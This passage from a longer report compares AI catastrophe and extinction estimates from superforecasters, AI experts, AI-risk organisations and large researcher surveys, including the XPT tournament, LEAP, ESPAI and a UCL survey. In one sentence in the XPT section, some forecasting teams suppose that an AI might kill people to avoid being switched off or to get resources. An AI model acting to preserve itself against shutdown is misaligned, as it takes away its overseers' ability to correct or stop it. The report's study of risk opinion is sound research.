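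Conditional estimates are also unstable. One question described two incidents in which AI kills increasing numbers of people. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant would have raised their estimate to 37% if this happened. After an hour's thought, the median was 17%.

### What the two groups agreed about

The groups gave similar probabilities for some near-term events. In both groups, the median probability was 5% that most people who had thought carefully about the problem would accept a theoretical solution to AI alignment by 2030, and 20% that AI would become a strongly partisan issue in the United States. The medians for an enforced international pause of at least six months in AI research were 5% and 3%. The groups disagreed sharply about dangerous abilities, as their answers to the METR question show, and about regulation. The median probability that the US government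 would by 2030 require testing of AI systems before deployment was 80% in the concerned group and 10% in the sceptical group.

Both groups also expected powerful AI, which the team defined as AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of thought. The median probability they gave for its arrival by 2100 was 88% among the concerned and 90% among the sceptics.

The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". In effect, most sceptics expect a takeoff lasting centuries. The sceptics argued that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that companies or governments might not deploy powerful AI widely. The median sceptic gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist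 by 2100 without wide deployment, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

At a participant's suggestion, the team also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10.

| Period of the first bad outcome from AI | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
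| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The groups put the risk over the whole period at 40% and 30%. The sceptics apparently expect many of the same problems, but later, and several of them called their own estimates worryingly high.

However, the agreement depends on which outcomes the question includes. For a collapse in well-being by 2100 because people misuse AI, the sceptics' median was 4%, higher than the concerned group's 2%. For an AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100, the concerned group's median was 12%, 600 times the sceptics' 0.02%. Including milder outcomes brings the groups' totals closer, but it doesn't show that they agree about extinction, even in the long run.

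### Which claim needs the evidence

Both groups accept that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagree about which claim is extraordinary. The sceptics find it extraordinary to claim that a species that has lasted for hundreds of thousands of years will die out within decades, since the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group finds it extraordinary to claim that humans will survive alongside more intelligent machines, since the arrival of humans led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents.

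Each side makes the outcome it expects by default look likely by listing what the other outcome would require. A participant with the alias Teshi called these two approaches "default-success" and "default-failure". For example, a sceptic might say that extinction requires four things: an AI powerful enough to cause it, a dangerous goal, a failure of human control and a way to kill everyone. If each has a 20% chance, the risk is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16%. A concerned forecaster might say that survival requires three things: a solution to alignment, careful developers and competent governments. If each has a 90% chance, all three happen 73% of the time and the risk is 27%.

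Neither calculation is reliable as it stands, because the conditions on each list are not independent. If a powerful AI with a dangerous goal exists, a failure of control is more likely. If the sceptic's four probabilities were 20%, 50%, 60% and 70%, each assuming the earlier steps had happened, the risk would be 4.2%. The concerned forecaster has a similar problem, since good governments could make up for careless developers, and survival might then not require both good governments and careful developers. A long list of conditions is good evidence that an outcome is unlikely only if each condition is necessary and remains doubtful after the others are met.

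A die example in *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a paper from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, shows more simply how much depends on the default. One face of the die is known to carry a star, and three others might. Someone asked how confident to be that a star will come up could answer 1/6, counting only the known face, while someone asked whether a star could come up might answer 4/6. Scepticism about AI resembles the first answer, since sceptics want a demonstrated danger before they count it, and concern resembles the second. Neither answer is neutral, and a person who thinks each uncertain face has a 50% chance of carrying a star would answer 2.5/6, or about 42%.

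Base rates, the frequencies of similar events in the past, might settle the question if people agreed on which events are similar. If humans have survived for 200,000 years and the risk of extinction has been about one in 200,000 each year, the risk from 2023 to 2100 is about 0.04%. The median sceptic's estimate of 0.12% is three times as high. But the 200,000-year record covers only the dangers of those years, which did not include AI.

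The comparison with other species has weaknesses too. The animals that humans displaced did not design humans, whereas people choose the data on which they train AI and can test it before they release it. Several sceptics expected AI trained on human material to learn broadly human values. The concerned group replied that a system can imitate human behaviour in training without acquiring human motives and may then act very differently in new situations.

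Readers debated the burden of proof in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project on the Effective Altruism Forum. One suggested that the concerned group relies on long theoretical arguments because of the position it defends. Nobody has ever built AGI or a technology that could kill everyone, so a sceptic can point to the historical record, while anyone who predicts a break with that record has to explain how it would happen.

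In reply, another reader argued that this explanation doesn't make such arguments more trustworthy. The reader said that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records is strong evidence against it. They also said that AI safety researchers have a motive to believe an argument that would make them some of the most important people in history.

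This reply is strongest against very confident estimates. It is a weaker defence of 0.1%, because the superforecasters earned their records on questions that mostly resolved within two years. Rosenberg and colleagues say there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change well over the much longer periods at issue here.

### Worldview or missing information

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups differ partly in worldview, including how much they trust theoretical arguments and which past events they use as a guide. If so, learning the same facts would not bring their estimates together. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes the mathematician Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people cannot disagree if they start from identical prior probabilities, know each other's final probabilities and know each other to be rational.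 A lasting disagreement therefore means that at least one of these conditions fails, and different priors are the most natural explanation here. But the theorem can't identify which condition failed, and the same paper notes that honest estimates are hard to share in practice.

There is fairly good evidence that the groups understood each other. In a closing survey, each side listed the other's best arguments, and these lists mostly matched the other side's own. Rosenberg and colleagues call the evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in the body of their report and "strong" in its conclusion. "Moderate" seems fairer. A forum reader noticed that the concerned group's own list began with its side of the burden-of-proof dispute, that survival requires many things to go right, and that the sceptics' version left this out.

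Participants' answers also show that new information could change their estimates a great deal. If METR or a similar group found the three dangerous abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, to 1%. If experts of the concerned group's choosing accepted a theoretical solution to alignment, that group's median would fall to 2%. Two months of conversation could not provide either kind of evidence. Both groups thought these events unlikely by 2030, so the events added little to the expected narrowing of the gap.

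With 11 people on each side, a few individuals can move a median, and many cruxes cannot be reliably ranked. Participants also misjudged what would change their estimates. Concerned forecasters mostly expected new policies to have little effect on their estimates, yet three lowered theirs during the project because AI policy was getting more attention.

Recruitment is a more serious problem. The team deliberately chose people whose estimates were far apart, so the gap between them doesn't show how much AI researchers or superforecasters usually disagree. Recruitment also affects what can be concluded from the lack of movement. The sceptics had spent months in the XPT and still gave extinction less than a 1% chance, so anyone its arguments had persuaded was no longer eligible. Staff at a foundation concerned about AI risk recommended some of the other group, and the team wanted people who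 could present the case for concern clearly. People chosen in these ways are probably harder to persuade than a random sample. A better test would recruit people without regard to their estimates, randomly assign half to the discussions, and measure everyone again months later.

Calling the difference a worldview also implies that it extends to other subjects. A forum reader pointed out that concerned participants would then also trust long theoretical arguments about, say, economics or climate. If they trusted such arguments only about AI, special pleading would be a better explanation. Rosenberg and colleagues collected no evidence on this and leave it to future research. They also suggest that training, personality and social incentives may affect how people reason.

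The estimates date from the weeks after GPT-4's release, and superforecasters' views may have changed since. Superforecasters in the institute's 2026 panel thought a major deadly AI event by 2050 was more likely than not, but the panels and questions differ, so this cannot show how any of the 11 sceptics would answer today. Most of the crux questions resolve in 2030, so the groups' short-range forecasts can then be checked against events. A group that forecast well would have earned some trust, but its estimate for 2100 would still depend on its assumptions about machines that did not exist when it was tested.

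## AI experts, other specialists and superforecasters

The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration came from the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The XPT is a better guide than the collaboration to how much AI experts and superforecasters usually differ, because its participants qualified through their expertise or forecasting record.

### How the tournament worked

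The XPT ran from June to October 2022. Of its 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research first identified superforecasters, and his team advertised for participants on the Effective Altruism Forum. Their call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, invited interested people to answer questions about their views on existential risk. Two analysts then classified the applicants by publications and work history, and a third settled their disagreements.

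Ezra Karger, an economist and the institute's research director, described the four stages in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams of either superforecasters or experts from all fields. Next, the institute combined superforecasters and experts into mixed teams. Finally, each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own. Participants explained their reasoning at every stage, writing more than five million words in total. Everyone estimated the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100 and answered a random selection of 45 shorter-range questions.

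Paying people for accurate forecasts of existential risk is difficult. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) write in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit the subject badly because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good early indicators are hard to find. Forecasters also could not be paid for correctly predicting extinction, because no one would be alive to receive the money. For questions about years after 2030, the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted the superforecasters' and experts' answers. Those whose predictions came closest scored highest. The institute also gave prizes for good written explanations.

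### What each group estimated

Rose Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, gives the medians below. A catastrophe means AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction includes any fall in the human population to below 5,000.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
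| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The AI experts' median is higher than the superforecasters' in every row, but the ratio is smaller for later deadlines. The superforecasters, like the sceptics in the later project, seem to expect any danger to arrive later. They also put the risk of a catastrophe by 2100 from nuclear weapons at 4%, higher than the risk from AI, but they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Many teams argued that killing people in remote places would take an AI system a lot of effort and serve no purpose, while others replied that an AI might do it to avoid being switched off or to get the resources.

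Only about 30 AI experts answered these questions, compared with 88 superforecasters, and estimates varied far more within the groups than the medians differed between them. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, a staff member reported that one superforecaster had initially put extinction from AI by 2030 at 21.9%. The lowest answer in that group was zero, and the median was one in a million. For extinction by 2100, the middle 90% of superforecasters and experts ranged from about one in a million to 37%, excluding seven people who answered zero. That range spans 5.6 orders of magnitude, while the medians of the two groups are only 0.9 apart. Whether someone is an AI expert is therefore a rather weak predictor of their estimate.

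Different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain a small part of the gap between the medians. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AGI would exist by 2070. It defined AGI as AI that could cheaply replace all human labour or would change the economy as profoundly. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ from the table because not everybody answered the later survey.) Under that assumption, the experts' median was six times the superforecasters', compared with nine times without it.

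The groups differed less about what AI will be able to do than about its effects. The median AI expert expected an advanced AI system in 2046 and the median superforecaster in 2060, with such a system defined by a list of abilities such as passing a two-hour Turing test. According to Karger, the experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave a 2% to 3% chance. Karger thinks this gap reflects a disagreement about whether societies will absorb new abilities gradually and under regulation, which would also reduce the danger.

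### What the discussion changed

The institute had hoped that experts would contribute knowledge, superforecasters would contribute good judgement, and the two groups would converge. But few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they have little fear that events will prove them wrong. They point out that strong believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but ordinary ones for the next few years, and overestimated how high other people's long-range estimates would be.

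Making ordinary short-range forecasts and extreme long-range ones is weak evidence of bias, since someone who correctly believed that AI would become dangerous only once it surpassed people would do the same. Overestimating other people's concern is harder to explain without some bias, because four months of discussion should have corrected it.

Participants also blame the format. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post about the results, quotes Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters. He thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he met, and noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he saw only a small fraction of the participants. He writes that efforts at persuasion were spread too thinly over 59 questions. Many superforecasters dismissed recent progress as hype, and his main success was with one who considered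 it a great mystery how an AI could understand causality. McCluskey sent him the work of Judea Pearl, who developed a mathematical theory of causation, and he came to see the problem as possibly solvable.

Other participants left similar comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One wrote that their teammates were a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and that feedback often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. Another doubted that they had ever changed their mind in a written comment thread on such a complicated subject. The later project removed most of these obstacles with paid hours and fortnightly video calls. Its participants hardly changed their estimates either, so a poor format can't be the main reason for the deadlock.

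Participants with the best reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predicted other people's answers, gave lower estimates. The five AI experts in the top fifth of their group gave a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all AI experts. The 16 superforecasters in the top fifth of theirs gave 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. If people who predict others' answers well are also more accurate about the distant future, the lower figures deserve more weight.

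The same result could have another explanation. People tend to assume that others think roughly as they do, so anyone with an unusually high estimate will probably guess too high for everybody else and score poorly, whether or not their own estimate is right. Hadshar notes that the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' answers. The superforecasters did better overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom had discussed forecasts with one another for years.

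### Surveys before and after the tournament

Specialists disagreed about AI long before the XPT. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) reports a survey, conducted in 2012 and 2013, of several groups with an interest in AI. People in speculative fields, such as the philosophy of AI and research on AGI, gave about a 20% chance that advanced AI would turn out extremely badly for humanity, while technical AI researchers gave about 7%. Across all groups, respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad result at about one in three, and their median date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence was between 2040 and 2050.

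The newest comparison comes from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the experts as computer scientists, economists and technologists, a broader group than the XPT's AI experts. In its ninth wave, in May and June 2026, the panel estimated the probability that AI would directly cause the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. This is the same event as the XPT's catastrophe. The panel gave one estimate for a world of slow AI progress up to 2030, in which AI is only a capable assistant, and one for a world of rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians for the experts:

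| AI catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

An expert who considers both scenarios possible should give an overall estimate between their estimates for each. Even the figure for rapid progress is below the 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave for 2100 with no assumption about progress. Experts may have become less worried since 2022, but the difference in participants explains the gap at least as well. Economists and technologists who joined a general panel on AI may have no special interest in extinction.

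The panel also estimated the chance that AI would cause a much smaller disaster by 2050, killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters gave this event a higher probability than experts did, although they give lower probabilities to the most extreme outcomes.

A person's profession seems to matter little for expectations about the near future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy professionals when the panel launched. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute's report on a later wave, finds that experts and superforecasters also expect similar progress on most questions.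 Where they disagree, the experts tend to expect more. These results concern what AI will achieve, mostly by 2030, so the groups could still differ widely over catastrophe.

### Two explanations for the gap

Specialists may give higher estimates because they know more. Someone who studies AI closely may see dangers that a generalist overlooks, and may notice sooner that a new system differs from the oversold ones of earlier decades. Success on short-range geopolitical and economic questions does little to prepare superforecasters to judge a technology that doesn't exist yet.

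Alternatively, people who already worry about a risk may be the ones who become its specialists, since few would spend a career on extinction from AI if they thought it almost impossible. The gap would then exist before they had learned anything about the subject. The XPT may have added further selection, because its experts had volunteered for months of work on existential risk and many had ties to the effective altruism movement. About 51% of them dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A commenter on the institute's announcement suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. Nobody has tested this or shown whether those who left were more or less worried than those who stayed.

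The nuclear experts in the XPT put the probability of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at about 0.5%, roughly seven times the superforecasters' figure. The ratio for AI was nearly the same. For natural causes such as asteroid impacts, the experts and the superforecasters both gave about 0.004%. Karger had wondered whether experts might handle small probabilities badly, and he concluded from this agreement that they don't do so on every subject.

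Specialists and superforecasters agreed on risks whose frequency can be estimated from the historical record and disagreed on the others. This is consistent with specialists knowing more about new dangers. It is equally consistent with selection, because the beliefs that led someone into a field influence their estimates more when there are few data. For asteroids, by contrast, the geological record limits how much someone's fear can raise their estimate.

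Surveys of AI researchers in general are more informative, because most of them did not enter the field out of fear. In ESPAI, researchers who had published at machine-learning conferences gave a median of 5% in 2022, above the 3% from the XPT's AI experts. ESPAI's question is broader and has no deadline, but that probably doesn't account for all of the difference between 5% and the superforecasters' 0.38%. Selection into the study of AI risk therefore can't explain the whole gap between experts and superforecasters. It better explains the difference that Müller and Bostrom found between theorists and technical researchers, two groups that both knew a good deal about AI.

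If knowledge were the main cause, teaching superforecasters about AI should raise their estimates. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration studied the subject for two months, and their median barely moved. This is only weak evidence against the knowledge explanation, because the institute had chosen people who remained sceptical after the XPT. A clean test would follow students from before they choose a speciality. If future AI safety researchers were already more worried than their classmates, that would indicate selection. If their worry rose during training, that would point to what they had learned or the people they had met.

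Good forecasters don't always give low estimates, either. Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters with an excellent record, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, according to a comment on the institute's summary. Only 13 people contributed, and the figure assumes that no catastrophe happens before advanced AI that can plan and act strategically arrives. A takeover also need not kill a tenth of humanity, so the estimate is not directly comparable with the superforecasters' 2.13%, though the definitions seem unlikely to explain such a large difference. The institute replied with a guess that Samotsvety's members had thought about AI for longer and had deeper technical knowledge, but noted that the XPT had more forecasters and gave them incentives.

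### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the results on three standard language-model tests, and to an AI system reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

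| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying these ratios gives a factor of about 65 in the experts' favor, but only if the results were independent. They are closely related, because all of them depended on language models improving faster than expected, so the combined evidence probably favors the experts by a factor nearer to that of a single result, two to four.

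Experts were less accurate than superforecasters on climate technology, where progress was slower than expected. By 2024, plants that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air were removing 0.01 million tonnes a year. The superforecasters' median forecast had been 0.32 million and the experts' 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. On both AI and climate technology, the specialists expected more change than the superforecasters did. The AI specialists may have been closer to the truth because they understood AI, or because specialists tend to expect rapid change in their own subject and AI happened to change rapidly.

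Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Members of the public did much worse. Individual participants in the tournament failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen.

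The institute then compared each participant's short-range forecasting accuracy with their estimates of catastrophe and extinction by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This weakens the case for trusting the lower estimates, because that case had relied partly on reciprocal scores and on the superforecasters' reputation.

Even if skill matters, this comparison might have missed it. The participants' scores covered bioweapons, energy and nuclear weapons as well as AI, so someone with insight into AI could have lost points on the other topics. The groups' scores were also close together, and when measured skill varies little, luck accounts for more of the differences and hides any correlation.

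The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%. If he has, the result will favor the experts, who gave it nine times the probability, but if he hasn't, it will barely favor the superforecasters, who gave that outcome 99% to the experts' 91%.

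## Employer, research area, seniority and citations

AI researchers who answer large surveys give similar catastrophe estimates whether they work at a university or a company. Estimates differ much more by employer among the few dozen people who work on AI risk itself, where the typical estimate at one organisation can be more than twice that at another. Surveys have barely measured the effect of research area or seniority, and they reach few people at the companies that build the most advanced models.

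### Universities and companies

In the 2023 round of ESPAI, the median answer to the direct extinction questions was 5% for respondents in academia and for those in industry. Grace and colleagues also compare the two groups on the five-outcome question about HLMI. The table gives each group's medians.

| Outcome for humanity | Industry | Academia |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 12.75% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% |
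| Neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% |

Company researchers were a little more hopeful than academics about good outcomes, but no less worried about bad ones. They could have been less worried, since people whose salaries depend on AI have a reason to play down its dangers, and people who fear it may prefer not to build it for a living. They could also have been more worried, since they may work with stronger systems and see more cause for alarm. These effects may all be small, or they may cancel out. Grace and colleagues also compare only the groups' medians, which can be equal even if the groups differ among people with high estimates.

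A second large survey also found only modest differences between workplaces. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed answers from 4,260 researchers whom their team at University College London (UCL) surveyed in June and July 2024. Company researchers were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. When asked what worried them most, 7% of company researchers named hype, compared with 4% of others, and 9% named jobs, compared with 7%. Hardly any named environmental damage, compared with 2% of university researchers. The paper does not list existential risk among the differences between sectors. Similar shares in every sector thought that most people do not understand AI's potential risks and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them.

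### Staff at the leading laboratories

"Industry" in these surveys means any company whose staff publish research, so the figure for company researchers is weak evidence about OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the team behind the 2024 ESPAI expects researchers at such frontier companies to be under-represented, because the companies publish less and less at the venues from which the survey draws its names. An engineer who helped to train a leading model but published nothing at those venues that year is not invited. Better wording, larger payments and more reminders cannot fix this, because they only affect people already on the list.

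When few of the industry researchers in a survey work at leading laboratories, the industry median is compatible with almost any opinion inside those laboratories. Suppose that 400 company researchers answer, that their median estimate is 5%, and that the 12 who work at leading laboratories all put the risk at 50%. Leaving those 12 out would move the median by only six places in the ranking, probably to another person who answered 5%.

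The UCL team invited researchers who had posted AI papers on a public preprint archive between January 2020 and February 2024. It chose the archive partly because people in companies use it too. The window is much longer than ESPAI's single year, so the survey could include people whose employers had since stopped publishing. The survey still misses anyone who never posted a paper there, and 77% of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations. O'Donovan and colleagues expect the problem of missing researchers who don't publish to get worse as companies with an interest in secrecy come to dominate AI research.

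Palisade Research's interviews with volunteers from the three companies do not fill the gap. According to SMARTmania, Palisade had published 12 of the 22 interviews it recorded. Only one of the 12 was with someone from Anthropic, and he had already left the company.

### Seniority and citations

Grace and colleagues found that neither years in the field nor number of citations had a significant effect on when researchers expected HLMI. This does not show that senior and junior researchers give the same catastrophe estimates, because timelines explain little of the variation in those estimates when the question sets no near deadline.

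Even for timelines, the lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't rule one out, because a small difference would be hard to distinguish from chance when individual HLMI dates vary so widely. Half of the respondents had also worked in their area of AI for five years or less, so the test mostly compares people early in their careers.

Seniority could affect catastrophe estimates without affecting timelines. Senior researchers may give lower estimates because they have seen several waves of excited predictions fail and so discount warnings as well as promises. They may also give higher estimates, because a secure reputation can make it easier to state a view that colleagues find strange.

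AI Impacts could check whether citation counts correlate with risk estimates, since it had both for its 2023 respondents, along with their years of experience. A correlation between citations and low estimates might reflect age or research area instead of professional standing, because citations build up with age and accumulate faster in crowded subjects.

### Research area

There is even less evidence on research area, although both large surveys had information that would allow a comparison. ESPAI asks respondents which area of AI they have worked in longest. Grace and colleagues use the answers to study whether progress in people's own areas has sped up, but they don't compare catastrophe estimates by area. The UCL team surveyed authors from four categories of paper: artificial intelligence in general, machine learning, computer vision, and language. It compared respondents' worries by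 gender, sector, optimism, views of the public and belief in AGI, but not by category.

Neither survey tests whether robotics researchers and language model researchers give different estimates, though there are reasons to expect they would. Someone who works on robots that can't easily fold laundry may find it hard to imagine a machine taking over the world, while someone who works on language models has watched them improve very quickly.

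ESPAI provides some indirect evidence that speciality matters little. The venues it added in 2023 brought in people from a wider range of specialities, yet researchers from the original two held very similar opinions to the full sample. This comparison understates any difference because the full sample includes the original group. For example, if 60% of respondents came from the original venues and had a mean estimate of 16%, and the newcomers had a mean of 11%, the full sample's mean would be 14%. The comparison would then show a gap of two percentage points, although the two groups differed by five.

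Müller and Bostrom found the largest known difference by type of work, which is between theorists and technical researchers. That comparison can't show whether, for example, language researchers worry more than vision researchers.

### Organisations that work on AI risk

Employers matter far more among people who study AI risk for a living. In May 2021, a staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. They worked at, or had recently left, MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the foundation Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, or the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

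In both questions, respondents estimated how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been", because humanity did too little technical research on AI safety (first question) or because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended (second question). The median answers were 20% for the first and 30% for the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%. Individual answers ranged from about 2% to 98%.

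The table shows the answers about AI systems failing to do what people intended, by employer.

| Employer | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI (5 people) | 80% | 70% |
| OpenAI | 21% | 26% |
| All named employers except MIRI (22 people) | 28% | 26% |
| No employer given (17 people) | 45% | 35% |

MIRI's median is 2.7 times OpenAI's. A higher median at MIRI is unsurprising, since its president, Nate Soares, calls extinction the most likely outcome. The exact ratio means little, because MIRI's median comes from five people and OpenAI's from at most 22. Another 17 of the 44 respondents named no employer, and some of them may also have worked at MIRI. No respondent named DeepMind as their employer, so the survey doesn't show what its staff think.

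Universities hire people with all sorts of views about extinction, but someone who puts the risk at 1% is unlikely to apply to MIRI or stay there. Colleagues may also persuade one another. The survey has no data on what people believed before they were hired, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

The survey's organiser may also have influenced the answers. Respondents knew that the organiser worked at MIRI and put a high probability on AI risk, and some had probably followed the online argument that prompted the survey. In 2017 the organiser had predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and the two university centres would put more than 10% on a statement similar to the one about too little safety research. Only 11 of the 19 respondents who could be matched to those employers (58%) did so. Among the technical safety researchers, 10 of 15 did, compared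 with one of the four who worked only on governance and strategy. Four people are too few to show that the type of work matters.

Another survey of the same small field from a year earlier found much lower estimates. Its 75 respondents gave a median of 10% and a mean of 23% for an existential catastrophe due to AI, even though the question covered deliberate misuse as well as malfunctioning systems. Only one of the 43 who named an employer worked at MIRI, which explains a small part of the difference. Excluding the five respondents who said they worked there from the 2021 survey lowers its mean from 40% to about 35%.

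The form of the question may explain more. The earlier survey offered a list of possible answers, 14 of them below 10% and only two above 90%, which could have made low answers seem normal. The 2021 survey let people type any number. Its phrase "drastically less than it could have been" may also sound like an easier condition to meet than the earlier survey's "existential catastrophe". The earlier survey also invited people from a broader set of organisations. One respondent in 2021 answered 50% and added that on a narrower reading the answer would be about 15%, a difference larger than the gap between the two surveys' means.

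These figures aren't comparable with ESPAI's because the 2021 survey includes futures in which humanity survives but loses most of what it might have achieved. Many machine-learning researchers answering ESPAI's question about extinction or severe disempowerment would probably leave those futures out.

### What researchers worry about most

The UCL survey seems to contradict ESPAI. Only 3.4% of the researchers who answered its question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" gave a reply that the team classified as existential risk. In the 2024 ESPAI, half of the respondents put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more. The most common answers in the UCL survey were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

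O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers see AI as a "normal technology" (a phrase from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor) whose worst effects come from the way people use it. They also criticise ESPAI, arguing that asking for a probability treats researchers as if they had special access to the future and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are.

The 3.4% figure for existential risk depends on how the team sorted about 3,700 written answers, some of which received up to three labels. The team used separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), safety in general (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). It put an answer saying that AGI was approaching and nobody was ready for it under safety. At most 8.4% of answers received a label for existential risk, alignment and control, or disempowerment, and the share is lower if some received more than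 one of the three. The combined share is more than twice the headline figure but still a small minority.

Belief that AGI is inevitable was much more strongly associated with this worry than workplace was. About half of the respondents (51%) agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed, and the rest took no side. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. These two percentages probably cover existential risk alone, because including alignment would make the overall share about 3%, which is less than the 4.0% who worried most about alignment.

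The pattern was reversed for hype, at 2% of those who thought AGI was inevitable and 10% of those who did not. As with timelines, the correlation does not show which belief came first.

### Naming a worry and giving a probability

A group with lower estimates of AI catastrophe can have a larger share of people who call it their greatest worry. This is because naming a greatest worry means comparing a danger with all others, while a catastrophe estimate measures that danger alone. In one hypothetical group of researchers, everyone puts extinction from AI at 10% and is almost certain that deepfakes will damage elections. If they name the harm they think most likely, none of them names extinction. In a second group, everyone puts extinction at 1% but names the harm with the highest expected number of deaths. Since 1% of humanity is about 80 million people, they all name extinction.

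Portfolio similarly argues that a researcher can consider an extreme risk far from negligible while worrying mostly about other problems day to day. People may also name a problem they see in their own work or feel able to influence.

One ESPAI question falls between the two. Respondents rate how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserves over the next thirty years, and they can call as many of them serious as they like. The table includes the 2024 results.

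| What respondents did | Share |
|---|---|
| Named existential risk as their one greatest worry (UCL) | 3.4% |
| Rated an AI that causes a catastrophe as a "substantial" or "extreme" concern (ESPAI) | 43% |
| Rated a powerful AI with badly set goals as a "substantial" or "extreme" concern (ESPAI) | 46% |
| Gave extinction or similar disempowerment a 10% chance or more (ESPAI) | 51% |

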